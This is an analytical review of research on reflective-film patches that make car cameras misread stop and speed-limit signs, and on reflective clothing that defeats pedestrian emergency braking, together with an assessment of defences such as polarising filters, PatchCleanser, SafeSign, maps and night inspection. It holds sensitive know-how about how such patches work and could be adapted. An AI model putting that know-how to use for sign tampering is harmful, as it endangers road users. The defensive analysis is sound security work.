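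D'Urso and colleagues also tested whether their patches did more than cover part of a stop sign. They compared three optimised patches with plain white and black squares, recording the detector's average confidence over 15 seconds with the vehicle stationary. At 30 cm, the large white square lowered confidence by 0.27, compared with 0.32 to 0.36 for the large optimised patches. At 60 cm, the large black square lowered it by 0.15, more than any optimised patch of that size did. A label or a lump of snow might therefore cause some of the same loss of confidence without an attacker.

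The effect of the large white square fell to 0.09 at 90 cm. The reflective patch on the stop sign did the opposite on the road, generally working better from farther away. The two experiments differ greatly in scale, but the contrast suggests that the film does not work only by covering part of the sign.

### Reflective clothing and emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the car detects an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted. Many systems detect pedestrians with a camera, sometimes supported by radar. High-visibility clothing often has retroreflective strips, which reflect headlight beams back towards the car much as sign sheeting does.

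Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested how such clothing affects automatic braking in three 2023 car models. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates car safety. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road from the near side in half of the test conditions and from the far side in the others. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, a retroreflective jacket with black trousers, or black clothing with retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk was unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux.

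The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one of its 53 runs, and in that run it slowed by more than 80%. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table shows their average speed reductions with dipped headlights, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Car and road lighting | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
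|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

The clearest result came from the Mazda, which at 20 lux cut its speed by 84% for a dummy in black but did not slow at all for one with reflective strips. On an unlit road the Honda did not slow for any outfit, so its zeros in that row can't be attributed to the clothing. With road lighting it slowed for black and white clothing but never for the jacket or the strips.

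Each figure averages at most six runs, which may explain odd results such as the Honda doing better at 10 lux than at 20 when the dummy wore white. Kidd and Spivey did not run statistical tests on so few cars. The result for the strips is still hard to attribute to chance, because neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed in any run with them.

More light generally helped when the dummy wore black. On an unlit road, high beams raised the average reduction from 0% to 40% for the Honda and from 30% to 68% for the Mazda. Signs need less extra light because their sheeting already reflects much of the headlight beam back to the car.

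AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, tested four other cars at the same speed, including a 2025 Toyota Camry and a 2025 Tesla Model 3. AAA's *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025) reports that the systems avoided 60% of night collisions, compared with none in 2019. High-visibility clothing had no consistent effect at night. The results ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to *AAA*, AASHTO Journal's summary of the research.

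### Six cars at their own limits

In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC published a night test of six cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. Ecomento's *ADAC-Studie* (2026) reports that the testers first used adult and child dummies without reflective clothing. For each car and scenario, they found the highest speed at which the car could still avoid a collision and used it as the reference for the tests with reflective clothing.

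All six cars avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest. Almost all of them failed when the dummy wore the standard reflective workwear worn by road crews, police and rescue workers, recognising it too late or not at all. Only the Mercedes coped with a child dummy in reflective clothing that carried a school bag and ran out from behind a parked car. The Austrian newspaper Heute reports that even the Mercedes had trouble with the workwear. It warned too late, or braked only partly and could not always prevent a collision.

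Testing each car at its own limit makes the comparison very sensitive to small delays. Suppose a car just manages to stop from 40 km/h by braking at 8 metres per second squared. If it recognises the pedestrian dummy a tenth of a second later, it travels another 1.1 metres before braking and hits it at about 15 km/h. A short delay could therefore explain some of the failures, but not those of the cars that did not react.

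The same design makes the vest result more convincing, because even a small loss of performance should have caused collisions. The cars' success with a child in dark clothing is partly due to that design, since ADAC chose the reference speed to ensure it. Reference speeds differed between cars, so ADAC warns against comparing them.

Pedestrian emergency braking has been compulsory in newly registered cars since July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, but the law does not require it to handle this scenario. Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* notes that Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, does not vary pedestrians' clothing in its tests. Kidd and Spivey worry that standard dummies encourage manufacturers to design systems too narrowly. ADAC still advises people to wear reflective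 clothing, because the benefit of being visible to drivers outweighs the risk that a driver-assistance system fails.

### Seeing an object and recognising it

ADAC believes the fault lies less in the sensors than in the software that classifies road users. If so, a car may detect something ahead but fail to recognise it as a person, and software updates could fix the problem in many cars already on the road.

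The vest result supports this explanation, because a reflective vest should also have caused trouble if reflected headlights simply blinded the camera. ADAC's experts suspect that strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers, cause the problem, and the strips in the IIHS test also ran along the limbs. Kidd and Spivey suggest that strips on black clothing may make a person look like separate pieces instead of one body. Drivers can recognise a person from the way such strips move, but the Honda and Mazda systems apparently could not.

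Radar did not prevent these failures. Two of the three cars in the IIHS test had it, so at least one of the two that did not respond to the strips had it. Some of ADAC's six cars had a camera and radar and others had only a camera, so the failures cannot simply be blamed on one type of sensor.

The image itself could still be part of the problem. Bright strips could make the camera shorten its exposure until dark trousers disappear into the background, leaving the software with little of the body to classify. The Honda responded to white clothing but not to the reflective jacket, but this does not show which explanation is right, because the white outfit covered the whole body and the jacket only its upper half. Kidd and Spivey leave open whether the hardware is inadequate or the algorithms are too brittle, and ADAC did not establish the cause for any individual car. To find the cause, researchers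 would need the camera images, the software's internal classifications and a record of when the car braked.

### From clothing to traffic signs

The clothing tests make one part of the patch attack more plausible by showing that retroreflective material can disrupt recognition in cars on sale, even when nobody has searched for a harmful arrangement. An attacker who can test many arrangements on a substitute recognition model might find a more disruptive one.

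But road signs normally shine under headlights, so a sign recogniser's night training images should include retroreflection. A pedestrian detector trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes may have seen few bright strips. The failures with reflective clothing could therefore come from a lack of training examples that affects sign recognition less.

The systems also respond differently to what they detect. Needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision, so a manufacturer has reason to require strong evidence before the car brakes. A wrong symbol on the dashboard is less dangerous, so the software may accept a sign with less confidence. A car that fails to brake for a person in reflective workwear may still read a sign with a reflective patch, and the reverse is also possible.

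The reflective patch disrupted sign recognition in the Yaris and the e-Note, but none of the clothing tests included either car. The Subaru performed very differently from the other two cars in the IIHS test, which is another reason not to apply one model's result to another. ADAC's spokesman makes the same point, but he suspects that cars with the same assistance system, especially models from the same manufacturing group, could share a weakness.

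## Polarising filters as a defence

Tsuruoka and colleagues suggested polarising filters in their 2024 pilot and tested them for the 2025 paper. The filters act on the light before it reaches the sensor, so they need no change to the recognition software.

Light is a wave that oscillates at right angles to its direction of travel. In light from the sun or an ordinary headlamp, the oscillations point in all of these sideways directions, and physicists call such light unpolarised. A linear polarising filter passes only the part that oscillates along the filter's axis. Half of the unpolarised light gets through, and it then oscillates in a single direction. If this polarised light meets a second filter, turned by an angle θ from the first, the share that passes is

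I / I₀ = cos² θ

When two polarising filters have parallel axes, the second passes all the light that comes through the first. At 45 degrees it passes half, and at 90 degrees, when the filters are "crossed", it passes none. These figures are for ideal filters. Real ones absorb some of the light they should pass and leak a little of the light they should block.

### One filter on the lamp, one on the camera

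Tsuruoka and colleagues call their defence DPR Shield, for dual polariser retroreflection. It places one polarising filter over the headlamp and another over the camera, with their axes perpendicular. They argue that a reflective patch returns the headlamp's light with its polarisation intact, so the camera's filter blocks it. The ordinary surface of a sign scatters the light and scrambles its polarisation, so about half of the reflected light gets through.

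For matte and mirror-like surfaces, this is standard optics. *Polarimetric Light Transport Analysis for Specular Inter-reflection* (2023) likewise describes diffuse reflection as leaving light unpolarised and mirror-like reflection as preserving its polarisation. It is less clear how retroreflective film behaves, and the team did not measure that separately.

They tested the defence on the trolley, 15 metres directly in front of the sign, where the attack had been strongest. They also tried a filter on the camera alone. The table gives the attack success rates.

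| Sign and patch film | System | No filter | Camera filter only | Crossed filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, microprismatic Type XI | Single-stage | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Stop, microprismatic Type XI | Two-stage | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| 65 mph, glass-bead Type I | Single-stage | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 65 mph, glass-bead Type I | Two-stage | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Stop, glass-bead Type I | Single-stage | 100% | – | 0% |
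| Stop, glass-bead Type I | Two-stage | 100% | – | 0% |

Both systems also read the bare signs correctly in every image taken through the crossed filters. The defence therefore worked well in this test, which used a stationary camera right beside the lamp and at one distance from the sign. The team did not try the filters on a moving car or with a production system.

The paper contradicts itself on several details. Its abstract gives a defence success rate of at least 75% for both signs "against micro-prism patches", and elsewhere the team have claimed 100% for both. But they used glass-bead film on the speed limit sign in their other outdoor tests, and say they kept the same materials for this one. The 75% figure almost certainly comes from the test with glass-bead film, which would mean that nobody has tested the defence against a microprismatic patch on a speed limit sign.

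The 4% in the single-filter test is attributed to different systems in the text and the table. In the text, it belongs to hiding attacks, which the team used against the single-stage system, but in the table it belongs to the two-stage system. The table is more plausible, because the two-stage system was also the one that recovered when the team moved the camera away from the lamp. According to an appendix, reflected light generally keeps its polarisation, although the defence relies on the sign's surface not preserving it.

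### Polarised light in prisms and beads

Factories have used crossed polarising filters for years, but to pick out a reflector's light rather than block it. A common type of sensor sends a beam to a reflector and registers an object when the beam stops coming back. A shiny object can go undetected because it reflects the beam itself. To prevent this, manufacturers put crossed filters on the emitter and the receiver and use a reflector made of corner-shaped prisms. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Photoelectric Sensors* explains that only light from the prisms reaches the receiver, because they change its polarisation. If a microprismatic patch did the same, crossed filters would suppress other reflections but leave the patch bright.

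According to the patent *Polarization Coupling Cube-Corner Retro-Reflectors* (Crabtree and Chipman, 2011), prisms with uncoated faces roughly depolarise the light, and about half of it returns polarised at right angles to its original polarisation. Half is also the theoretical limit for a prism with three identical, ordinary faces. Prisms with metal-coated faces leave the polarisation nearly unchanged. Banner Engineering's *Benefits of Polarized Coaxial Optics for Detecting Clear Objects* simplifies the change to a 90-degree turn, which would let all of the returned light through.

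Uncoated prisms behave this way because of total internal reflection, in which light inside a clear material hits the surface at enough of a slant to reflect completely. Each reflection delays the part of the wave that oscillates in one direction more than the part at right angles to it. A ray can strike the three faces in six different orders, and its final polarisation depends on the order.

Murphy and Goodrow (2013), in *Polarization and far-field diffraction patterns of total internal reflection corner cubes*, calculated the result for a glass prism that faces the light squarely. For four of the six orders, the part of the wave that crossed filters would pass has an amplitude of 0.755, where the whole wave has an amplitude of 1. For the other two it is 0.270. Intensity is the square of amplitude, so the average share of the light that changes over is

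(4 × 0.755² + 2 × 0.270²) / 6 ≈ 0.40

Because the prism is symmetrical, this share is the same whichever way the first filter points. The calculation also gives about 40% for acrylic, a clear plastic. Murphy and Goodrow's laboratory measurements broadly agreed with their theory, as did earlier measurements in Liu and Azzam's *Polarization properties of corner-cube retroreflectors* (1997).

These measurements used single prisms. O'Brien, Faulkner and Edwards (1999), in *Optical properties of a retroreflecting sheet*, measured a commercial sheet and found that it returned the polarisation "largely unchanged" for light arriving up to about 40 degrees from the perpendicular. This supports Tsuruoka and colleagues and is how metal-coated prisms should behave. A patent for a floating-image display, *Aerial Image Display Device*, specifies a retroreflector that maintains at least 50% of the polarisation,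 which would be unnecessary if every film did so. Microprismatic films evidently differ, and it remains unclear which kind the Type XI film is.

Glass beads barely change the polarisation of light, because most of the light they return passes near the middle of the bead, meets each surface almost squarely and reflects once from the backing. This is why most glass-bead tape does not work with crossed-filter sensors, and why the team's glass-bead patches looked dark through the crossed filters. The team reports no such darkening for the Type XI film, which hints that some of its light may have passed through the filters.

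The filter's effect also depends on the camera's position relative to the lamp. In Murphy and Goodrow's results, the changed light from the six orders cancels out in the exact direction of the lamp, so the centre of the returning beam keeps its original polarisation and the changed light lies farther out. The prisms in retroreflective sheeting are about 0.1 to 0.2 mm across (Kawagishi et al., 2017, *Comparison of Divergence Angle of Retro-Reflectors and Sharpness with Aerial Imaging*). In green light, the central spot from a perfect prism 0.15 mm across would reach about 0.26 degrees from the centre, or 7 cm from the lamp at a distance of 15 metres.

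Even an uncoated microprismatic patch might therefore appear dark to a camera mounted right against the lamp. A windscreen camera 85 cm from the lamp, at 1 to 3 degrees, would be well outside the central spot and could receive much more of the changed light. The 7 cm is only a rough guide because imperfect prisms blur this pattern, but the trolley may have provided an unusually favourable test of the defence.

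### Blocking or simple dimming

The table shows how much of the returning headlight would reach the camera with ideal filters, compared with no filters.

| Surface | Camera filter only | Both filters, parallel | Both filters, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matte paint | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Glass beads or metal-coated prisms | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Uncoated prisms | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Tsuruoka and colleagues' explanation works only if the patch is from the second row and the sign is from the first. But real signs are retroreflective, as they acknowledge in their background section, so crossed filters would darken a glass-bead sign along with a glass-bead patch. The bare signs in the trial stayed readable, perhaps because their sheeting was prismatic or because there was enough light from other sources, which only the camera's filter reduces. The team do not report the type of sheeting or the light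 level.

Crossed filters could make some combinations of patch and sign face worse. In the earlier worked example, headlights added 109 cd/m² to a Type XI patch and 17.5 cd/m² to the Type I face of a stop sign. If the patch has uncoated prisms and the face has beads, crossed filters would leave about 22 cd/m² on the patch and almost nothing on the face. On a dark road, the dimmed patch would be nearly the only part of the sign still visible to the camera.

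Dimming may explain part of the defence's success. When only the camera has a filter, the headlight is still unpolarised, so the filter halves the light from everything in view. This cut the attack's success rate on the stop sign from 100% to 4% for the two-stage system. Two filters remove more light, which could explain why they cut the rate to zero without any special behaviour of the film.

Dimming is a weaker explanation for the single-stage system, which still failed in 89% of images with one filter. In the earlier test, moving the camera 25 cm from the lamp probably cut the light returned by the patch to about a fifth, but the attack on this system still succeeded in at least 96% of images. Crossed filters would also leave a fifth of the light from uncoated prisms, yet they stopped the attack completely. This suggests that the film preserved the light's polarisation, at least at the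 position tested, and that the filters blocked nearly all the light it returned. The comparison is loose, though, because filters also dim the surroundings and the estimate of a fifth relies on ratings for unprinted film.

On the speed limit sign, a patch may cause errors because it looks dark. The team write that crossed filters darken glass-bead patches until they contrast with a white background, which would make the dark rectangle a side effect of the defence. The patches may also be black themselves, and the team give this as the reason the single filter failed on this sign. Either explanation could account for the 25% of images that the two-stage system still misread. Having the software also check an unfiltered image could help if the filters darken the patch, but not if the patch is already black.

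The team could separate blocking from dimming in an evening with the equipment they already had. They would keep both filters on, fix the exposure, and turn the camera's filter from parallel to crossed. The filters absorb the same share of unpolarised light at either setting, so a matte card would look equally bright throughout. A film that preserves the light's polarisation would fade from 50% to nothing, while one with uncoated prisms would fade only from 30% to 20%. If the recogniser already read the patched sign with the filters parallel, dimming would be the more likely cause. Repeating the test with the camera farther from the lamp would show whether the defence still works where a real windscreen camera sits.

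### The cost in light

Real filters lose more light than ideal ones. Suppose each passes 42% of unpolarised light and 84% of light already polarised along its axis. With crossed filters, the camera would then get 18% of the usual headlight from a matte surface and 14% from a sign with uncoated prisms. The light reaching a sign falls with the square of the distance, so a sign that is just bright enough to read at 100 metres would have to be

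100 × √0.14 ≈ 38 metres

away, if nothing else changed. That is about the distance an automated car needs to stop gently from 50 km/h. Many signs are far brighter than a camera needs, so the loss in practice could be smaller. A pedestrian in dark clothing has no such margin.

Tsuruoka and colleagues concede that the filters reduce the light and propose stronger headlamps. The lamp would have to produce 2.4 times as much light to give the driver the same view as before, and its filter would have to withstand the heat of the light it absorbs. With that lamp, oncoming drivers would notice no difference. Restoring the camera's view of a matte object, however, would take 5.7 times as much light, and the beam leaving the car would be 2.4 times as bright as it is today, which would dazzle oncoming drivers. Lengthening the camera's exposure from 5 to 28 milliseconds instead would bring back most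 of the motion blur described in the last section.

The direction of the filters' axes also matters. Glare from a wet road is mostly polarised horizontally, so a vertical filter on the camera would reduce it. If the headlamp filters were horizontal, the camera's filter would also block light from the headlamps of oncoming cars fitted with the same system. This would reduce glare, but a camera that switches the high beams off for other traffic has to detect those headlamps. With diagonal axes, their light would pass through the camera's filter, because a diagonal appears mirrored from the front and the oncoming light would be aligned with that filter.

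Windscreens are another difficulty, because slanted, stressed glass can alter the polarisation before the light reaches the camera. A turn of only 10 degrees would let through 3% of the blocked light. In the earlier example, white film returned about a thousand times as much headlight as matte paint, so with this leak the film would still look about sixty times as bright as the paint. Plastic can also depolarise light, and Machine Design's *Sensor Sense* reports that shrink-wrapped goods sometimes cause errors in crossed-filter sensors for this reason. Headlamp covers are plastic too, so a filter behind the cover might not deliver cleanly polarised light, and one in front of it would be exposed to grit and car washes.

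The front camera usually does more than read signs. Crossed filters would darken road markings, which contain glass beads that reflect headlights, and make lanes harder to follow at night. They would also darken bead-based strips on clothing, which might prevent some of the confusion seen in the pedestrian braking tests or might make the wearer harder to detect.

Tsuruoka and colleagues point out that some cameras can already measure polarisation. A sensor with filters at different angles over its pixels could record several versions of the scene at once. The software could use a crossed image only to check signs, and the other images for everything else. The car would still need polarised headlights.

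### No test of an adapted attack

All the patches in the trial came from a search that assumed a camera without filters. Tsuruoka and colleagues did not test an attack designed to defeat the filters, and they acknowledge that one might work, since a small change in a sign's appearance can fool a recogniser. They also suggest that an attacker might combine several kinds of film. The zeros in the results therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the filters.

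A stronger test would repeat the search with the filters in the scene. The team's Blender model simulates the colour and brightness of the returned light but not its polarisation, so they would first have to measure how each film changes polarisation at the angles of a real windscreen camera and add this to the model. They would then have to photograph the new patches through the filters on both glass-bead and prismatic signs.

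## Software defences, maps and sign inspection

Polarising filters need new parts on the headlamp and the camera, whereas a software defence could reach existing cars in an update. A map or a sign inspection might expose a patch that the software misses. Tsuruoka and colleagues tested one software defence, PatchCleanser, on reflective patches. There appear to be no published tests of other software defences on these patches, so the remaining evidence comes from other attacks.

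### Covering the sign piece by piece

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) is based on the idea that a classifier will probably name an image correctly once a blank square (a mask) covers the whole patch. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser makes 36 copies of the image, each with a mask in a different place, and runs the classifier on all of them.

If all 36 answers agree, PatchCleanser accepts the answer. If 35 copies of a patched stop sign come out as "speed limit" and one as "stop", PatchCleanser takes the odd copy and adds each of the 36 masks to it in turn. If the first mask covered the patch, the second masks only hide parts of a clean sign, so the answer should stay "stop", and PatchCleanser returns it. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will cover it and probably change the answer, in which case PatchCleanser discards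 that copy. If it discards every minority copy, it returns the majority answer.

If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, then provably no single patch up to the assumed size can make PatchCleanser return a wrong label, regardless of the patch's appearance or position. Thirty-six masks give 666 combinations, including each mask on its own. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under all of them. Checking this requires the true label, so a car cannot check whether the guarantee covers the sign in front of it.

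On ImageNet, which contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, the best version of PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. It classified clean images almost as accurately as the undefended classifier. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for classifiers that give each image one label, so PatchCleanser was a reasonable choice for the test.

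### The test on reflective patches

Tsuruoka and colleagues ran PatchCleanser at its default settings on the signs and patches from their outdoor tests.

| | Bare stop sign | Bare 65 mph sign | Patched stop sign | Patched 65 mph sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without defence | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct with PatchCleanser | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Certified | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PatchCleanser stopped none of the attacks and made the stop sign unrecognisable even without a patch. A single mask can cause this second failure. If a blank square over part of the word changes the label from "stop" to something else, and adding a second mask never changes that label, PatchCleanser outputs the wrong label.

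The certified rates are unrelated to reflective film because certification uses only clean images, so a rate on patched signs has no clear meaning. A rate of 0% on bare signs means that in every image, at least one combination of masks caused the classifier to misidentify the sign.

The team conclude that masking suits cats and dogs but not traffic signs, where every region may carry meaning. But the default settings were also wrong for these patches. They assume a square patch 32 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, which is 2% of the area. The reflective patches could take up 6.25% to 18.75% of the rectangle around the sign. Xiang and colleagues warn that underestimating the patch undermines the defence, and they give a rule for choosing the masks:

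s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

In this rule, n is the width of the image, p is the width of the patch, and k is the number of masks in each row, which is 6 by default. The step from one mask to the next is s, and the width of each mask is m. The table applies the rule to square patches of the largest allowed size, in an image cropped exactly to the sign.

| Patch | Share of image | Patch width | Mask width | Most that two masks can hide |
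|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser default | 2% | 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 16% |
| 65 mph sign | 6.25% | 56 pixels | 84 pixels | 28% |
| Stop sign, two-stage system | 12.5% | 80 pixels | 104 pixels | 43% |
| Stop sign, single-stage system | 18.75% | 97 pixels | 118 pixels | 55% |

A default mask covers about 8% of the image, which is too little to cover either stop-sign patch at full size, whatever the patch's shape, so the defence's guarantee could not hold for these patches. With correct settings, the classifier would instead have had to recognise a stop sign with about half of it missing. On ImageNet, the certified share fell to 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter of the image.

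The settings do not obviously explain the failure on the bare stop sign, since smaller masks should do less harm. Image size might explain it, because the default values would produce masks that each hide a third of the sign in an image only 64 pixels wide. The description of the test doesn't give the image size or explain how the team applied a defence for classifiers to the detector in their single-stage system.

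### Training a classifier to expect masks

More recent work supports part of the team's conclusion. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images with two classifiers for German signs, evidently because ordinary sign classifiers perform poorly on masked images. After the same classifiers were trained to handle masked images, the certified rates rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on clean signs fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Masking can therefore work on many signs if the classifier is trained for it.

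These results cover digital patches that took up 2.4% of the image, far less than the reflective patches did. In the same study, real attack patches lowered the undefended classifiers' accuracy only to between 70.0% and 80.7%, while the reflective patches lowered it to zero. The retrained versions reached 80.9% and 85.7% with the defence, but the patches had been designed to fool the undefended classifiers. An attack designed to fool the defence could lower accuracy further, but not below the certified rate if the patches were of the assumed size.

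Training also cannot restore missing information. With a mask over its first digit, a 65 mph sign could equally be a 55 or 75 mph sign. Larger patches will cause this problem more often.

PatchCleanser's proof assumes that the attacker can change any pixel inside the patch but none outside it. Reflective film may also break this assumption, because a bright patch can spread glare over neighbouring pixels and can make the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens the whole sign. A mask over the patch would not remove the darkening. None of the digital tests includes this effect.

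Slow processing is a smaller obstacle. The most accurate setting took 672 milliseconds per image on ImageNet, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 9 metres. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some video frames or running the masked copies in parallel.

### Repairing the image

Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe SafeSign in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*. They built it to counter projected-light attacks. It tries to restore an attacked sign before the image reaches the recogniser, and it requires no change to the recogniser.

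The team trained one neural network to add disruptive patterns to selected blocks of clean sign images. A second network learned to combine several spoiled images into one that the recogniser could read, and six images at a time were enough. For the test, the team generated 3,000 images for each of four published attacks, which use infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projected graffiti. With SafeSign, three recognisers averaged 94.7% accuracy, a gain of 54.8%. This appears to mean percentage points, which would put accuracy without repair at about 40%. On clean signs, the repair changed accuracy by less than 0.5% on average, so SafeSign avoids the harm that PatchCleanser did to the bare stop sign.

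It might carry over to film, because the second network never saw the four attacks during training and a reflective patch also spoils one region of the sign. But the team did not test film, and they seem to have worked entirely with computer-generated attacks on images from public datasets.

More importantly, the team drew each set of images at random from images of the same type of sign, although SafeSign is supposed to combine views that a camera collects as the car approaches. A letter spoiled in one image may therefore be intact in the next. During a real approach, every frame shows the same sign with the patch in the same place, so later frames help only if the patch's effect changes. In the driving tests, it changed on the stop sign but hardly at all on the 65 mph sign.

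Film can also hide more of a sign than a projector does, because it covers the print, while projected light leaves the print in place. A saturated patch leaves no detail in the image to recover, so the network has to infer what was there. That is fairly safe for an octagon with "ST" still visible, but not for a speed limit. Cao and colleagues trained the network to produce images that get the right label, and such a network could also draw a clear, convincing but wrong digit. They report no test against an attack designed with SafeSign in place.

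### Training on reflections and detecting them

A manufacturer could train the recogniser on images of patched signs. Tsuruoka and colleagues have a Blender scene that could produce thousands of these images, with different films, positions and lamps, but they did not try this training. It would go further than training for ordinary changes in brightness, because only the film on each sign would light up.

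The closest evidence is from SafeSign's comparison tests. Recognisers trained on one kind of light attack did noticeably worse than SafeSign when tested on all four kinds. Those trained on all four were still 13.8 points behind. A recogniser trained only on rendered reflections might likewise learn patterns specific to the renderer, including any error in how brightly the rest of the sign shines. A convincing test would use new patches designed against the retrained recogniser and photographed on real signs.

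Another approach is to look for the patch itself. Kühr and colleagues wrote a detector for their spinning infrared display. It finds areas where red, green and blue are all close to their maximum, then checks whether the surrounding pixels contain more very high red and blue values than green ones, because infrared light leaves a magenta fringe on their sensor. Across more than 180,000 images, the detector caught between 55% and 99% of active displays, depending on the test, and raised two false alarms in about 27,000 harmless images.

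A test for saturated areas with a magenta fringe would probably miss most reflective patches. Under the headlamp, only the Type XI film came close to the maximum in all three colours, and the fringe around a red patch would be red or yellow rather than magenta. Searching for any saturated area on a sign could also flag white letters and new white sheeting, which can saturate too. A better clue, which nobody appears to have tried, might be a bright rectangle whose edges match no part of the sign's standard design.

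### Comparing frames, exposures and sensors

Software could also compare two records of the same sign. No one has published a test of the following checks as defences against reflective patches, but earlier measurements give some idea of which might work.

Comparing successive frames would help detect errors on the stop sign, because both research models read it correctly in some frames during the approach. A car could treat a late or unstable reading as a warning, as well as storing it, as many production systems do. YOLOv5 misread the 65 mph sign in every frame, so comparing its readings would not reveal the error.

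A second, shorter exposure could bring a saturated patch back within the camera's range. In the earlier worked example, halving the exposure lowered the patch from 255 to 139, so a red patch would look red again. It would still be six times as bright as the sign face around it, but the colour may matter, because red circles on the visible spinning display fooled the classifier far less reliably than blue ones.

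A second camera, farther from the headlamps, would receive less of the light reflected by the patch. The trolley tests come closest to testing this, and in them moving the camera slightly sideways stopped only the stop-sign attack on the two-stage system. On a dark road, the sign itself would also appear dimmer in the second camera's image, because its sheeting reflects less light in that direction.

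Lidar could find a reflective patch without reading the sign, although Pavlitska and colleagues argue that it cannot make up for a misread sign. It measures how strongly a surface returns its laser light, and because its receiver sits close to its laser, retroreflective film gives a strong signal by day and night. A patch of a different grade of film from the sign could therefore stand out. A lidar with measuring points 0.1 degrees apart would place about 9 by 9 points on a 30-inch sign at 50 metres, and about 29 by 29 at 15 metres. That may be enough to outline a large patch. However, very strong returns can saturate a lidar, and a patch of the same grade as the sign might not show up.

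### What a map can supply

A map can tell the car which sign to expect. Tsuruoka and colleagues dismiss this defence as impractical. High-definition maps are expensive, and the team point out that even the robotaxi company Waymo has them only for limited areas. Maps also go out of date and omit temporary signs. The team cite Wang and colleagues' finding that 12 of 13 major manufacturers rely on cameras alone to recognise signs.

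These objections are weaker for speed limits than for driverless cars in general. A high-definition map records lanes and kerbs to within centimetres, but a speed check needs only the limit for each stretch of road, which ordinary navigation maps already include for many roads. In the European Union, every new car has needed a speed assistance system since July 2024, and the rules let manufacturers take the limit from a camera, a map or both. The figure of 12 out of 13 reflects manufacturers' choices and is not evidence that the alternative fails.

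It is harder to decide what the car should do when the map and camera disagree. If each is right about 95% of signs and their errors are independent, both are right about 90% of the time, so they would disagree on roughly one sign in ten with no attacker involved. Disagreements would therefore be too common to serve as an attack alarm, but the car can still respond to them cautiously.

When the camera and the map disagree, the car could, for example, obey the lower limit. A car whose camera read 60 km/h on a patched 30 km/h sign, as the e-Note's did, would then keep to the map's 30. The rule also works at roadworks where a temporary sign lowers the limit, if the camera reads the sign correctly. If someone has patched the temporary sign, the map has only the old, higher limit. The rule also wouldn't stop an attack that produces a falsely low reading, which could make the car slow down suddenly.

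For stop signs, the map has to record each sign's position. Such a map would protect well against a hiding attack, because the car could stop at the recorded position without seeing the sign. The car would also occasionally stop where a road crew has removed a sign. We can learn little about map defences from the production-car drives. If the researchers put up the 30 km/h sign for the experiment, no map would have listed it.

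Map operators could also collect readings from many cars. The Yaris failed on the bare sign in 5% of drives and on the patched one in 60%. If ten similar cars passed at night and their results were independent, the chance that at least three would fail is 99% at a patched sign and 1% at a bare one. Rain or a blocked view would make many cars fail together, so an operator would need to compare nights and check whether cars read the same sign correctly by day. Someone would then have to inspect the sign in person.

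### Inspection at night

Road authorities already check signs, but for how well they reflect light rather than for patches. The US Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices requires them to use a method that keeps signs above minimum coefficients of retroreflection. The minimums for stop signs match the recommended values given earlier, and the minimum for the white of a speed limit sign is 50.

An authority can meet this duty by sending trained inspectors out at night or by measuring signs with a retroreflectometer. It can also replace signs at a certain age, or replace all the signs in an area together, without inspecting each one at night. The manual sets no fixed interval for inspections, so the interval varies between authorities.

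A daytime check is unlikely to reveal film that matches the sign. At night, the patch glows when seen from a car, because the inspector sits close to the headlamps and inside the cone of returned light. But inspectors are looking for signs that are too dim, so a sign with a bright patch may seem to be in excellent condition. Asking them to report uneven brightness as well would take little extra effort. On foot, they could see the same glow at dusk by holding a torch beside the eye.

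A handheld retroreflectometer measures a spot a few centimetres across. On a Type I stop sign with a red coefficient of 14, a reading on a Type XI patch might be 87. Three readings on the face and one on the patch would average 32, far above the minimum of 7. Comparing that average with the white letters could still expose the patch, because letters with a coefficient of 70 would return only 2.2 times as much light, below the required ratio of three. However, four randomly placed readings would all miss a patch covering 15% of the face about half the time.

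The interval between inspections limits how long a patch can stay up if nobody else reports it. If an authority inspects every sign once a year at night and inspectors notice every patch, one put up at a random time would last six months on average. If they notice only half of the patches, the average rises to a year and a half. Inspecting every two years instead would double both averages.
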